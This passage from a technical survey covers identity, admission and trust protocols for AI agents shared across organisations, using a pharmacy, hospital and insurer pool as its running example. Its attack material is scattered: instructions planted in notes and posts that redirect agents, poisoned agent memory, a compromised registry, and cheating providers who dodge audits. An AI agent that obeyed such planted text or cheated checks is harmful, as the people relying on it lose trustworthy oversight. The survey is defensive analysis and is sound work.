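Many agents don't hold their model's weights. They send text to another company's interface and receive an answer, so a report about the agent's own machine can't show which model produced the answer. The company might have replaced the model with a cheaper one.

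A user can test for this by repeating a prompt and comparing the answers with those of a reference copy. Suppose the approved model answers "yes" to some question with probability p = 0.6 and the substitute with probability q = 0.5. To limit both false alarms and missed substitutions to 5%, the user needs roughly

n = [1.645 × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(q(1 − q))) / (p − q)]²

independent answers, which is about 265. If the company substitutes the model in only one request out of ten, q rises to 0.59 and n to about 26,000. Better prompts would reduce these numbers, but a company that recognises the test could use the approved model just for those prompts. Without a reference copy, the user can detect that a model has changed but not whether it was the promised one to begin with. And even a convincing test can't certify one particular answer.

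A proof of inference can tie a particular output to a particular model. The company first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. With each answer, it sends a mathematical proof that those weights produced this output from this input. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights, and the user doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer. But these proofs require a great deal of computation. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls them prohibitive and presents attestation as the efficient alternative. Otsuka and colleagues mention another method, SVIP, which also ties an output to a particular model.

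Attestation costs much less, but the company must cooperate and its hardware must be secure. The attestation report must also cover the answer, because evidence that a machine loaded the approved weights in the morning doesn't show that it answered a request that afternoon. Omega does this by signing the input and result along with the model's measurement. For checking a single payment decision, that signed record would be more useful to the hospital than any number of test prompts.

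### The same bytes, a different action

If the hardware is sound and the report belongs to the current connection, a valid report shows that the hardware loaded the measured bytes, but not how a model with those weights will act on new input. If the pharmacy's agent obeys instructions planted in a laboratory note, its measurements will still match, because the note was input rather than software.

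More frequent reports help detect changes to the agent's configuration. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) calls for an agent to supply fresh evidence of its capabilities, policies and permissions before a high-impact action such as a payment. This would reveal whether somebody had given the agent a new tool since it joined. Mihalcea and colleagues acknowledge that a change between the check and the action can still go unnoticed.

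Other researchers attest to something closer to behaviour. AEGIS, the system in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), checks an agent's observed actions against limits derived from its authorised job. This might catch the pharmacy's agent sending records to an unknown address, but not wrongly approving a claim if approving claims is part of its job. *Proof-of-Guardrail* uses attestation to show that a guardrail, a safety check on an agent, ran. The hospital could be confident that the pharmacy hadn't switched the guardrail off, but it would still need other evidence that the guardrail recognises a planted instruction.

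## Prototypes built for AI agents and what was measured

Cryptographers designed group keys, threshold votes and hardware reports mostly for phones, file-sharing networks and servers. Since 2025, several research groups have built or proposed complete systems for AI agents. SAGA, from Northeastern University, has some of the most detailed published tests.

### SAGA's contact rules

In the design that Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, describe, each operator decides which other agents may contact its own. A central service called the Provider keeps the registers of operators and agents and enforces these rules. For the pharmacy's agent to reach one of the hospital's, the steps are:

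1. **User registration.** Somebody at the pharmacy registers with an email address, a passphrase and a certificate for a signing key. The Provider asks an outside identity service to confirm that this is a real person.
2. **Agent registration.** That person generates the agent's TLS keys, a long-term access key and a batch of one-time keys. They sign the public halves and the agent's network address, then upload everything with a contact policy. The Provider checks the signatures and signs the finished record. The hospital has registered its own agent in the same way.
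3. **Request.** The pharmacy's agent asks the Provider for the hospital's agent. If the hospital's policy allows the contact, the Provider hands over the address and one of the hospital's one-time keys.
4. **Shared key.** The two agents connect over mutual TLS and combine the hospital's one-time key with the pharmacy's access key by Diffie–Hellman.
5. **Token.** The hospital's agent uses the shared key to encrypt an access token containing a nonce, an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the pharmacy's public access key. The pharmacy's agent attaches the token to every request. When the token runs out, it returns to step 3.

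The Provider has only the public halves of these keys, so it can't compute the shared key.

A contact policy is a list of patterns, each with a budget of one-time keys. In one of Syros and colleagues' examples, any agent from a certain company may have 25 keys, its calendar agents 10, and Alice's calendar agent 15. The most specific matching pattern applies, so Alice's agent gets 15. A budget of −1 blocks an agent.

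The Provider counts these budgets separately for each pair of agents. If the hospital allows each of the pharmacy's agents 25 keys and the pharmacy registers ten agents, they can collect 250 keys in total, provided the hospital has uploaded that many. Syros and colleagues write that SAGA prevents Sybil attacks because each agent needs a unique, registered identity. But the protocol doesn't limit how many agents one verified person may register, so agents with different identities can belong to the same person. The register does show which agents belong to the same account.

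### Eight attackers and three office tasks

Syros and colleagues built the system and attacked it with eight adversarial agents, seven of which failed outright. Six of the seven tried to connect without a certificate, without a key or token, with an expired token, with another agent's registration record, with a token issued to someone else, or in breach of the contact policy. The other tried to register copies of itself without a human.

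The eighth attacker held a valid token, so the hospital's agent in our example would have accepted its requests until the token expired or reached its limit. Syros and colleagues count this as a success for SAGA because the limits contain the damage. That is reasonable for an attack that takes hundreds of messages, but a single request might be enough to submit a fraudulent claim.

Syros, Suri and colleagues also checked the *SAGA* protocol with two automated provers, ProVerif and Verifpal. Their conference slides (2026) list three proven properties: authenticated agent registration, authenticated communication between agents, and secrecy of that communication. The slides list defence against prompt injection as a non-goal. An agent that has read planted instructions keeps its tokens and its place in other agents' contact policies.

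To measure the effect on real work, the researchers had pairs of agents schedule a meeting, compile an expense report and write a blog post. All the pairs finished, but some tasks had stricter tests of success than others. The expense total had to match a known figure, while the blog post only had to be saved under the right filename.

| Task | Model | Time spent by the model | Network time | Added by SAGA |
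|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0 s | 0.79 s | 0.165 s |
| Expense report | GPT-4.1 | 26.9 s | 1.32 s | 0.165 s |
| Blog post | Qwen-2.5, 72 billion parameters | 363.6 s | 1.32 s | 0.165 s |

SAGA therefore added about 0.6% to the quickest task. These figures come from a calculation that places one agent in Asia, the other in Europe and the Provider on the US west coast. For m requests, with Q allowed per token, the total overhead is

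(round trip to the Provider + 7 ms of cryptography) × ⌈m / Q⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A larger Q spreads the cost over more requests, but it also gives a thief more requests per stolen token.

### Why SAGA keeps a centre

The Provider is a central trusted party in nearly every sense. Syros and colleagues assume that it follows the protocol, though it may watch who contacts whom. In the design, an outside certificate authority vouches for keys. In the prototype, that authority ran inside the Provider, so one service issued certificates, admitted users and decided which agents could contact each other.

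Syros and colleagues chose a central Provider because agents need a directory to find each other, and a central one is a natural place to enforce owners' rules before any contact. It also ties every agent to a verified person. They object that A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, has no way to enforce such rules, and that a fully peer-to-peer alternative has no way to govern contacts. These are arguments about convenience and control, and they did not build a decentralised version for comparison. They did keep the Provider out of the agents' conversations, so it is less of a bottleneck and doesn't need access to what the agents write.

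A central register can also serve many agents. Syros and colleagues report a capacity of about 270 million agents with the register split into seven parts, each copied to five machines. This figure depends on how long tokens last. If each agent makes one request a day, 270 million agents make 187,500 requests a minute, within the 100,000 to 200,000 that the system sustained. If tokens expired after an hour, the same machines would serve only about 11 million agents.

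### A Provider that cheats

Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), two of whom had helped design SAGA, dropped the assumption of an honest Provider in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*. They took over parts of the Provider and carried out 16 attacks, such as registering a user without checking their identity, copying passwords, and issuing one-time keys that a contact policy forbids. A compromised Provider could also confirm that it had revoked an agent while discarding the request.

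Ordinary replication doesn't stop this, because it assumes that every working copy of the register gives correct answers. It uses 2f + 1 copies to survive f crashes. Byzantine agreement tolerates f copies that give false answers, but it needs 3f + 1 copies and far more messages between them. Laws and colleagues built a Byzantine version of SAGA, called SAGA-BFT, with four database copies, one of which could give false answers. It handled about 1% as many of the most common requests as ordinary SAGA did.

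The difference is less dramatic for a single task. In a calculation with agents in Europe and Asia, SAGA-BFT added 2.45 seconds and SAGA added 0.32, while the models' work took 8 to 34 seconds. That might be acceptable in a pool of six that seldom needs new tokens. But the throughput tests replicated only the database, not rule enforcement, so a complete version would probably be slower. All the copies ran on one machine, and none belonged to a separate organisation.

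Laws and colleagues also tried to catch a dishonest Provider after the fact. In one method, a monitor compares each request with the resulting change to the database and raises an alarm if the two don't match within 100 milliseconds. It detected every attack in the test and kept about 95% of SAGA's throughput. However, Laws and colleagues have the cloud company that hosts the Provider run the monitor, so the members would have to trust that company.

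Operators can run the other method themselves. They send the Provider test requests whose correct answers they know, such as an attempt to contact an agent they have just revoked. If the Provider cheats on a fraction a of requests, the chance of catching it within k tests is

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

In the experiment, the Provider cheated on 30% of requests, and three useful tests ran every 15 seconds. At that rate, the chance of detecting the cheating within a minute is 98.6%. If the Provider cheated on only 1% of requests, the chance would fall to about 11%. Both figures assume that the Provider cheats auditors as often as anyone else. If it cheated only the hospital, it would pass every audit the insurer ran. Auditing reduced throughput by about 15%.

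None of these defences stops a Provider from leaking the information it holds. Byzantine agreement makes the copies agree on the register, but every copy can still read it.

A hybrid design puts only the most sensitive agents on Byzantine fault-tolerant replicas. With one part in ten protected this way, the average overhead was 0.63 seconds, about twice SAGA's. This average slightly understates the delay for agents on the protected part, who wait as long as they would if every part were protected.

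Published accounts of replication in SAGA are inconsistent. The conference slides report measurements of a replicated SAGA, but Laws and colleagues write that SAGA's code implements neither replication nor splitting, and that they had to add both.

### MAGIQ's proof and its costs

A large quantum computer could break SAGA's keys and signatures. NIST's draft advice is to phase out such methods from 2030 and stop using them after 2035. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) replaces SAGA's methods with quantum-resistant ones and also limits how many messages each agent can send in a session.

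They count messages with a hash chain. Suppose the insurer's agent may send three messages. It starts from a secret s₀ and computes

s₁ = H(s₀), s₂ = H(s₁), s₃ = H(s₂)

where H is a hash function. Its owner signs s₃ and the number three. The first message reveals s₂, and the receiver checks that hashing it gives s₃. The second reveals s₁ and the third s₀. The agent then has nothing left to reveal, so it can't send a valid fourth message. In the full protocol each hash also includes the session and the partner's name, which prevents the agent from spending the same chain twice with different partners.

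When one agent coordinates several others, it makes a chain for each partner. Its owner combines the ends of all the chains into a hash tree and signs only the top hash. Each partner gets a short proof that its chain belongs to the tree. The agents still talk in pairs, without a group key.

Avizheh and colleagues prove that no efficient attacker can distinguish MAGIQ from an imaginary version in which a perfectly honest party handles registration, authorisation and message counting. This holds even when other protocols run at the same time. It goes well beyond what the automated provers showed for SAGA, because it covers the enforcement of owners' limits as well as secrecy and authentication. The proof assumes that:

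- the certificate authority and the agents' owners are honest;
- the Provider follows the protocol and stays available;
- at least one of the two agents in a session is honest;
- the attacker chooses which agents to corrupt before the protocol starts.

The last assumption matters most for AI agents. The proof allows a corrupted agent to do anything, so it covers a pharmacy that joins with bad intentions, but not an honest agent that turns malicious after reading planted text partway through a session.

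MAGIQ is also supposed to let anyone verify who sent a message, but the protocol doesn't clearly achieve that. After a signed opening message, the agents authenticate messages with tags computed using a key they share. The hash chain shows that the insurer's agent sent a second message, but the hospital's agent also has the key, so it could replace the contents and compute a matching tag.

The quantum-resistant methods cost little during a task and a great deal before it.

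| Cost | SAGA | MAGIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Registering an agent, owner's computer | 15 ms | 36.0 s |
| Registering an agent, Provider | 213 ms | 5.4 ms |
| Data to set up one session | 2.12 kB | 88.65 kB |
| Initiating agent's work per request | 1.44 ms | 0.03 ms |
| Data per request | 0.59 kB | 0.56 kB |
| Time added to a two-agent task | 0.165 s | 0.176 s |

Registration takes 36 seconds because it includes preparing a tree of one-time signing keys. Avizheh and colleagues treat this as a one-off delay, which is fair for an agent that runs for months. But the newer model Qwen-3.5 took only 7.3 seconds to do its part of scheduling a meeting, so an operator that registered a new agent for every such task would spend most of the time on registration. The signing scheme also requires that no one-time key is used twice. Two running copies of an agent could undermine its security by reusing a key,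 as with the reuse of random numbers in FROST.

MAGIQ's protocol takes up a larger share of total task time as models get faster. Its overhead was about 2% of the time taken by the quickest tasks with Qwen-3.5. With one coordinating agent and two partners, the overhead was 0.336 seconds.

### From a shared ledger to an identity card

BlockA2A tries to replace a Provider with a blockchain. Agents have decentralised identifiers, smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) enforce access rules, and the ledger holds evidence of what agents did so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. In a later paper on its successor, InterSAGE, BlockA2A's developers, Zou and colleagues, name three obstacles to this approach: the delay before a transaction takes effect, the fee for each transaction, and the need for every participant to use the same ledger.

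InterSAGE gives each agent an identity card that binds four things:

- the developer, through the key that signed the agent's code;
- the code itself, through a hash;
- the operator, a person whose identity a login service has confirmed;
- the context, meaning the organisation's account, the environment and the region.

The card also contains the agent's public key and the maximum permissions the agent can ever have. Most older schemes bind a key to only one of the four. Someone who stole the pharmacy's login could not use it to claim a different developer or swap in different code. The card records the code as it was when the card was issued, so showing what the agent runs today would take further evidence, such as a hardware report.

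When two agents meet, the session can include only permissions that both cards allow. If the hospital's agent may read test results and approve payments, and the pharmacy's agent may read test results and order drugs, the session can only allow reading test results. The contacted agent's own policy can narrow these permissions further but can't widen them.

Zou and colleagues describe three modes of mutual attestation, in which agents verify each other. In the local mode, both agents run on one machine, and a protected component called the kernel holds their private keys and performs the whole check without using the network. In the mediated mode, a separate service passes challenges between two kernels, stores the results of earlier checks and issues session tokens, while the private keys stay in the kernels. In the direct mode, the kernels contact each other without this service, which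 is slower because each must look up the other's card itself.

Agents look up cards in the Global Agent Registry, which signs every card and can revoke it. All three modes depend on the registry, including the direct mode, which Zou and colleagues call fully decentralised. Their security analysis assumes that the registry is honest. The registry could be one service, a federation or a ledger. A federation would spread the trust among several bodies, while a ledger might bring back the delays and fees that Zou and colleagues wanted to avoid.

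The exchange also has gaps as written. Each agent signs only a nonce that it chose itself, so its partner can't be sure that the signature is fresh. The signed data also doesn't name the partner, the kind of omission Lowe exploited in 1995. The agents derive their shared secret by hashing the two nonces and the two signatures, all of which they have just sent to each other, so anyone who reads the exchange could compute the same secret. InterSAGE is meant to run on top of existing channels, and an encrypted channel would hide these values from outsiders, but not from a service that relays them. A careful proof would probably reveal these problems, but Zou and colleagues leave detailed proofs and benchmarks to later papers.

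### Orange's ledger and its handshake

Budzyn and colleagues at the telecommunications company Orange use a permissioned ledger, in which only approved parties may take part. It stores just identifiers, public keys and lists of revoked credentials. The credentials themselves stay with the agents, which keeps private data off a record that nobody can erase. An agent gets a short-lived credential for each task and loses its permissions when the task ends.

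When a monitoring system flags an agent as compromised, it triggers a smart contract that replaces the agent's keys or revokes all its credentials. But the agent's TLS certificate comes from SPIFFE and stays valid until it expires. Budzyn and colleagues note that the other agents must check the ledger during every handshake to shut the agent out immediately. Because the response is automatic, an attacker who can make an honest agent look compromised may be able to get it removed.

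Budzyn and colleagues' handshake evaluation addresses the problem illustrated by MAGIQ's 88 kilobytes, which is the size of quantum-resistant authentication data. A signature with ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant standard, takes 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for a common signature today. A certificate chain contains several signatures, so the handshake can exceed what a connection allows in its first burst of data and need extra round trips. The difficulty is size rather than computation, since checking an ML-DSA signature is faster than checking the older kind. Budzyn and colleagues therefore evaluate KEMTLS, a variant of TLS in which a party proves its identity by decrypting a value instead of signing one. They test it with public keys that the agents received in advance, so the handshake doesn't have to include them. This suits a pool with stable membership better than one where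 unknown agents constantly appear.

Removing a central directory creates new problems. Laws and colleagues point out that the directory of AGNTCY, an open agent project, spreads its records over many machines but does not account for dishonest ones.

### Who does which job

| Design | Vouches for keys | Admits | Revokes | Group key | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | Certificate authority, Provider | Provider, under the contacted agent's policy | Each owner, through the Provider | No | Automated proofs; tests of attacks, speed and tasks |
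| SAGA-BFT | As in SAGA | As in SAGA, once enough copies agree | As in SAGA, once enough copies agree | No | Speed tests with a replicated database |
| MAGIQ | Certificate authority, owners | Provider, under both owners' policies | Owners, through their policies | No | Security proof; tests of speed, data and tasks |
| BlockA2A | Identifiers on a ledger | Smart contracts | Smart contracts | None described | Framework; delay and fees found limiting |
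| InterSAGE | Global registry | Registry, then the contacted agent's policy | Operator or registry | None described | Description and informal analysis |
| Orange | SPIFFE, with a ledger | Credential issuers | Monitor, through the ledger | None described | Handshake evaluation; the rest described |

All six designs cover identity and permission between two agents, and the best of them back this with proofs and measurements. None lets members vote on whether to admit a newcomer. The copies in SAGA-BFT vote only on whether to record a change, not on whether the pharmacy should join. The designs also don't give a pool the shared key that MLS would provide.

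The pool of six would therefore have no single membership to grant or withdraw. Under SAGA, the hospital, the insurer and the laboratory would each decide whether the pharmacy's agent may contact theirs. If the pharmacy's agent later misbehaved, each would have to block it separately, because owners can deactivate only their own agents. If the laboratory forgot, the pharmacy's agent could keep contacting the laboratory's agent, which might still be sharing results with everyone else.

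## Published standards and deployed software

Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM) can give a pool both a shared key and a single list of members, which none of the research prototypes does, and operators can already install it. It comes from AGNTCY, an open-source agent project, and carries messages for other agent protocols such as A2A. Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues (2026), all at Cisco, describe the current protocol in *Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)*, a draft they submitted to the IETF as individuals on 2 November. No working group has adopted the draft, and it expires in May 2027.

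### Names, routing nodes and the moderator

A SLIM name has four parts, such as pharmacy/claims/reviewer/a3f9. The operator chooses the first three, and the software derives the last from the agent's authenticated identity. A sender can use the first three parts to reach any available instance of the service, or the full name to reach a particular one.

Messages pass through routing nodes, which read the names and some session data but don't need the content. If the group uses MLS, agents encrypt the content before sending it, so the nodes can't read it. Whoever runs a node can still see that the pharmacy and the insurer are exchanging messages, and how often.

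MLS is optional, however. Without it, only the encryption on each connection protects the content. A message from the hospital to the insurer that crosses two nodes might travel over three TLS connections, and each node would decrypt it before passing it on, so both nodes could read the patient's test results.

Every group has a moderator, the participant with authority to invite and remove members. Suppose the hospital's agent created the pool's channel and is its moderator. The pharmacy's agent joins as follows:

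1. The pharmacy sets up an identity for its agent, either with an identity provider or as a DID derived from a key. The agent connects to a routing node and subscribes to its own name.
2. The hospital's agent looks for pharmacy/claims/reviewer, and an available instance answers.
3. The hospital's agent invites that instance.
4. If identity binding is switched on, SLIM verifies the newcomer's identity and checks that it matches the name.
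5. If MLS is switched on, the newcomer's KeyPackage is validated, and the hospital's agent distributes the update that gives all six members a new key.
6. The newcomer can now send and receive on the channel.

With steps 4 and 5 switched off, the pharmacy's agent could join under a name that SLIM hasn't verified. Muscariello and colleagues state that the last part of a name is a routing identifier and doesn't prove identity.

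The insurer and the laboratory have no part in these steps. They could vote beforehand and ask the hospital to carry out the result, but the draft has no mechanism to make the hospital comply.

### What the moderator and the identity provider keep

The moderator decides who is admitted and removed. It also sets the order of membership changes, which avoids forks. But the pool can't admit or remove anybody while the hospital's agent is offline.

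Replacing a moderator looks difficult. The draft describes no procedure for it, and SLIM derives the channel's identifiers from the moderator's identity and the channel's name, so a new moderator would probably need a new channel. If the hospital's agent misbehaved, the other members' best option might be to leave and start another group.

This is still less centralised than having one service run every group, because each group has its own moderator. When an agent uses SLIM to call several others at once, it creates a group for the call and becomes that group's moderator.

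The identity provider confirms agents' identities. It might also limit how many identities each organisation gets, but SLIM doesn't require this, so the pharmacy could still bring six agents if the moderator invited them. The draft doesn't specify whether the four organisations share one provider or accept each other's.

Agents that go offline remain members and can rejoin later. If MLS is on, SLIM updates their keys when they rejoin. This is convenient during maintenance, but an agent stolen while offline also remains a member until the moderator removes it.

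### Stronger claims in an earlier description

SLIM's guarantees depend partly on its settings. Several features that an AGNTCY blog post about version 1.0 describes as built in are conditional in the November draft.

| Feature | AGNTCY's blog post | November 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption | For all agent communications | Optional for each session |
| Authentication | Built in | Depends on configured providers; identity binding is optional |
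| Names | Based on DIDs | DIDs allowed but not required |
| Delivery | Automatic retries, acknowledgements and ordering guarantees | Retries and acknowledgements configurable, not guaranteed for every session |

The software may have changed less than its description, since the sample code in the blog post already has a setting that turns MLS on. The draft is also not entirely consistent, because its introduction presents MLS as ensuring confidentiality, while its security section limits this to when MLS is enabled.

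AGNTCY's quick-start example uses a shared secret and an unencrypted connection to a routing node on the same computer. This is reasonable for a first test, but a single secret shared between organisations would let members impersonate each other, as any group key does.

### What an A2A agent card shows

A2A handles tasks between agents and does not cover group membership. Before the hospital's agent can send a task to the pharmacy's agent, it needs that agent's network address and accepted login methods. A2A puts these in an agent card, a small file that also lists the agent's name and skills. Agents usually publish the card at a fixed path on their operator's website.

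At first contact, the hospital's agent downloads the card over an encrypted web connection. The website's certificate shows that the file came from the pharmacy's domain, so A2A relies on the same certificate authorities as ordinary browsing.

Version 0.3 of A2A, released in July 2025, added optional signatures to cards. Signatures are most useful when a card comes from a directory, because the directory's certificate shows only who delivered the card. If the hospital's agent already knows which public key belongs to the pharmacy, it can check the pharmacy's signature and detect any change to the card.

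A card is public, so holding a copy proves nothing about the holder. A signature doesn't guarantee that the card's contents are true, since a pharmacy could sign a card that exaggerates its agent's skills. The check also works in only one direction, so the pharmacy's agent still has to authenticate the hospital's, using one of the login methods on the card. A2A leaves issuing the necessary credentials to other systems.

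The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST that agents and the tools they call often have no signed metadata and no identifier that others can look up globally, though it gave no count.

### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, connects agents to tools and data. Booth and colleagues note that it relies on existing standards, mainly OAuth, for authorisation. Suppose the pharmacy's agent wants to use the laboratory's server of test results. Under the versions of MCP published in 2025, first contact goes roughly like this:

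1. The agent sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the address of a file that names its authorisation server, the service that issues tokens for it.
2. The agent picks a random value v and sends the authorisation server a hash of it, H(v), along with the name of the server it wants to use.
3. A person with an account at the laboratory logs in and approves the access. The authorisation server returns a one-time code.
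4. The agent exchanges the code for an access token and reveals v. Someone who intercepted only the code can't do this, because v can't be worked out from H(v).
5. The agent attaches the token to each request. The laboratory's server checks who issued the token, whether it has expired and whether it is meant for this server.

The last check stops a dishonest server from taking a token that it received from the agent and using it at the laboratory.

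The procedure shows that someone with authority approved the access. It doesn't necessarily identify the running agent, since one OAuth client identifier can cover many instances. An ordinary access token also works for anyone who steals it. An OAuth extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) addresses this. The token contains a fingerprint of the agent's public key, and the agent signs each request's address, method and time with the matching private key, so a thief needs the private key as well as the token.

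The 2025 versions make authorisation optional, and the procedure applies only to servers that agents reach over the web. A tool that runs on the agent's own computer usually takes its credentials from local settings. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people often leave such credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs.

### SPIFFE's certificates for running programs

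SPIFFE gives a running program a certificate without first giving it a password. Booth and colleagues list it, together with its implementation SPIRE, as one way to identify and authenticate agents. At the pharmacy, the process would be:

1. A helper program on each machine proves to the pharmacy's SPIRE server which machine it is running on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
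2. The AI agent asks the helper for a certificate.
3. The helper asks the operating system about the process that made the request, such as which user account and container it runs in.
4. The helper compares the answers with rules that an administrator wrote. If they match, the agent receives a certificate that contains a name such as spiffe://pharmacy.example/claims.
5. The agent uses the certificate for mutual TLS and gets a new one before it expires. SPIRE's default lifetime is one hour.

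Stolen certificates therefore soon stop being useful. Copies of an agent that match the same rule usually get the same name, although each has its own key. An administrator can make the rules stricter, for instance by requiring the program file to have a specific hash. But if the agent's prompt comes from a separate file or from a user, SPIRE can still issue a valid certificate after the prompt has been changed.

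SPIFFE has no global authority. Each organisation signs certificates for its own programs, and others accept those certificates only after importing its root keys. For n organisations to all accept one another's certificates, they need n(n − 1) imports, or 12 for four organisations. When an organisation first imports another's keys, it needs a way to check that they are authentic, and it often relies on a web certificate for this.

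| System | Checked at first contact | Who vouches | What a deployment can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | The agent's identity and its match with the name | Configured identity provider | Identity binding and MLS |
| A2A | The website's certificate, any card signature, then the caller's login | Certificate authority and the card's signer | Card signatures |
| MCP | The token's issuer, expiry and intended server | Authorisation server | Authorisation as a whole |
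| SPIFFE | The certificate's signature and name | Each organisation's own server | Stricter checks on the program |

### NIST's case for existing standards

Standards bodies disagree about how much of this needs replacing. NIST wants to build on existing identity standards because, according to its August post, early deployments repeat old mistakes. People give agents their own passwords, and developers give them keys that don't expire and that open an entire service. If the hospital's agent logs in as a physician, no one can tell from the log whether the physician or the agent approved a payment.

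Developers can already avoid this with short-lived tokens that allow one narrow task. NIST also wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. NIST accepts that the standards will need to evolve, but thinks ignoring them would bring back old vulnerabilities.

Booth and colleagues plan to publish a practice guide, with examples built in a laboratory from commercially available products. The standards they may use include SCIM, which lets organisations create, update and delete accounts across many systems. SCIM could speed up the removal of a withdrawn agent, though it doesn't handle authentication. In October, Booth (2026) continued NIST's series with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, after the August post had announced a sequel on design principles.

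Some readers objected in comments on the August post. One pointed out that an agent can change tools, delegate work or find another route to its goal once it has permission. Even if each step is authorised, nobody may know whether the steps together still match what the user wanted. Another argued that permissions limit what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

A commenter from the company Hushmesh raised a problem that is closer to the pool's. Whoever relies on another organisation's agent also relies on that organisation's staff, infrastructure and key management, and these dependencies accumulate when agents call other agents. If a task passes through k organisations, and each independently has a probability p of being compromised, the probability that at least one is compromised is

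1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 2% and four organisations, that is 7.8%. The dependence is real, although Hushmesh has an interest in the conclusion because it is developing an alternative based on cryptographic identifiers. An alternative design could make the dependence easier to check but would still require trust in somebody's machines.

### Passing on limited authority

The OpenID Foundation and several IETF groups extend OAuth to cover chains of delegation. A single login doesn't suit agents well. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* describes agents that run for minutes, act for several parties in one task, and hand work to subagents that have their own permissions.

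Suppose a physician asks the hospital's agent to settle a claim, and the agent passes part of the work to a subagent. The physician may approve payments of up to £500, the agent up to £200 and the subagent up to £50. The service that receives a payment request needs to know that the subagent is acting for the physician and that its limit is £50. Several extensions supply parts of this:

- Token exchange lets the agent swap the physician's token for one that names both of them.
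- Rich Authorization Requests replace a broad permission such as "payments" with a specific one, such as £50 to a certain pharmacy for a certain claim.
- Transaction Tokens carry the context of a request along the chain, which helps to ensure that authority shrinks as agents pass it on.
- The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant lets a company's login service vouch for a user to another application, so that the user doesn't have to approve every connection separately.

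NIST's August post mentions all of these except token exchange, so NIST and the groups extending OAuth differ mostly in emphasis. NIST concentrates on getting organisations to use existing standards, while the other groups are working on what those standards can't yet express.

The OpenID Foundation says more work is needed, partly because current systems have no standard way to distinguish two agents that use the same model in different contexts. An attacker could therefore take an identity trusted in one context and reuse it in another. For example, if a pharmacy's agent is approved to check prescriptions, the same identity shouldn't automatically work when the pharmacy instructs the agent to negotiate prices.

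The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) argues that traditional identity management assumes long-lived human accounts, whereas agents are short-lived, update themselves and act for many users at once. It proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity tied to claims that others can verify.

OAuth works best inside one organisation, where everyone already relies on the same authorisation server. In the pool, the laboratory would have to decide whether to accept assertions from the pharmacy's login service. The extensions add detail about the request but don't give the laboratory any more reason to believe the pharmacy.

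### Credentials without a shared provider

Agents from different organisations often have no identity provider in common, which is the main argument for decentralised identifiers. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry association, and a W3C community group on agent protocols both favour identifiers that need no central issuer. An agent can show a verifiable credential to anyone, and the verifier can check the signature without asking the issuer. The check therefore works when the issuer is offline, and the issuer doesn't learn which organisations the agent deals with.

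SpruceID, a company that sells credential software, recommended that agents carry their permissions as signed credentials in a digital wallet, where other systems can inspect them. It also suggested writing the permissions in a formal language, so that an organisation could analyse everything an agent might be allowed to do before the agent acts.

The proposals keep some central services. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) argues for decentralised authentication, but its design includes a naming service and a unified global layer that manages sessions and enforces policy. That layer is meant to revoke access consistently across different systems. A credential that anyone can check offline is harder to revoke, because a verifier that doesn't consult a current list can still accept it after the issuer has withdrawn it.

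The four organisations in the pool would also have to agree on issuers. Accepting a single licensing board would take four decisions instead of 12, but it would make the board a central party for vouching.

NIST's position seems stronger for agents inside one company, where a shared provider already exists and the tools have been in use for years. The case for decentralised identifiers (DIDs) is better between organisations, a setting that Booth and colleagues left out of their first project. W3C's DID specification is a standard, but the W3C group's work is not, because community groups can publish specifications but not W3C standards.

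### What operators actually do

Every system described here depends on choices that its specification leaves to operators. A specification can establish that a removed member can't decrypt later messages when a SLIM group uses MLS, but only deployment data could show how many groups turn MLS on, how many A2A cards are signed, or how often anyone checks the signatures.

The available evidence suggests that authentication practice is weak. NIST describes credential sharing as a common pattern, based on public comments and conversations with people in the industry. This is good evidence that the practice exists, but people who respond to a government request aren't a random sample, and NIST gives no percentage. Otsuka and colleagues cite a more specific figure, that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys. But this figure counts organisations rather than agents, and one large platform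 may run more agents than hundreds of small companies.

Trade publications report similar problems. *Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents* (Jones, 2026) covers a report's warning that non-human identities are outgrowing the systems meant to track them. *AI agents change the identity security question in the middle of enterprises’* (Burt, 2026) covers data from the identity company Hypr on the familiar problems that agents cause. Companies like Hypr have a commercial interest in finding such problems, but NIST, which has no such interest, describes many of the same ones.

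There is also little evidence of good performance. AGNTCY reports that real-world deployments of SLIM deliver messages in less than a second with MLS enabled, but it does not give the number of deployments, the group sizes or the network conditions. The result could come from three agents in one data centre or hundreds spread over several continents.

The pool could also require a person at each organisation to approve every new agent. However, NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them, a habit that attackers already exploit by flooding users with login prompts. If the pharmacy started a new agent for every task, the hospital's staff might face dozens of requests a day and could end up admitting almost any agent.

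## Evidence on how agents behave after admission

The pharmacy's agent is admitted once but may then work in the pool for months. In that time, it could start approving bad claims or leaking patients' records even though its key is still secret and its certificate still valid.

### Five ways an agent can change

An outsider can change an agent's behaviour most quickly by planting instructions in text it reads. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 such attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents, including 60 duplicate posts from one account. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed.

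Memory can make the change last. Many agents keep notes in files and read them at the start of each session, so an instruction that gets into the notes carries over to later sessions. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes 2024 research in which harmful effects persisted for a long time after an attack reached an agent's memory.

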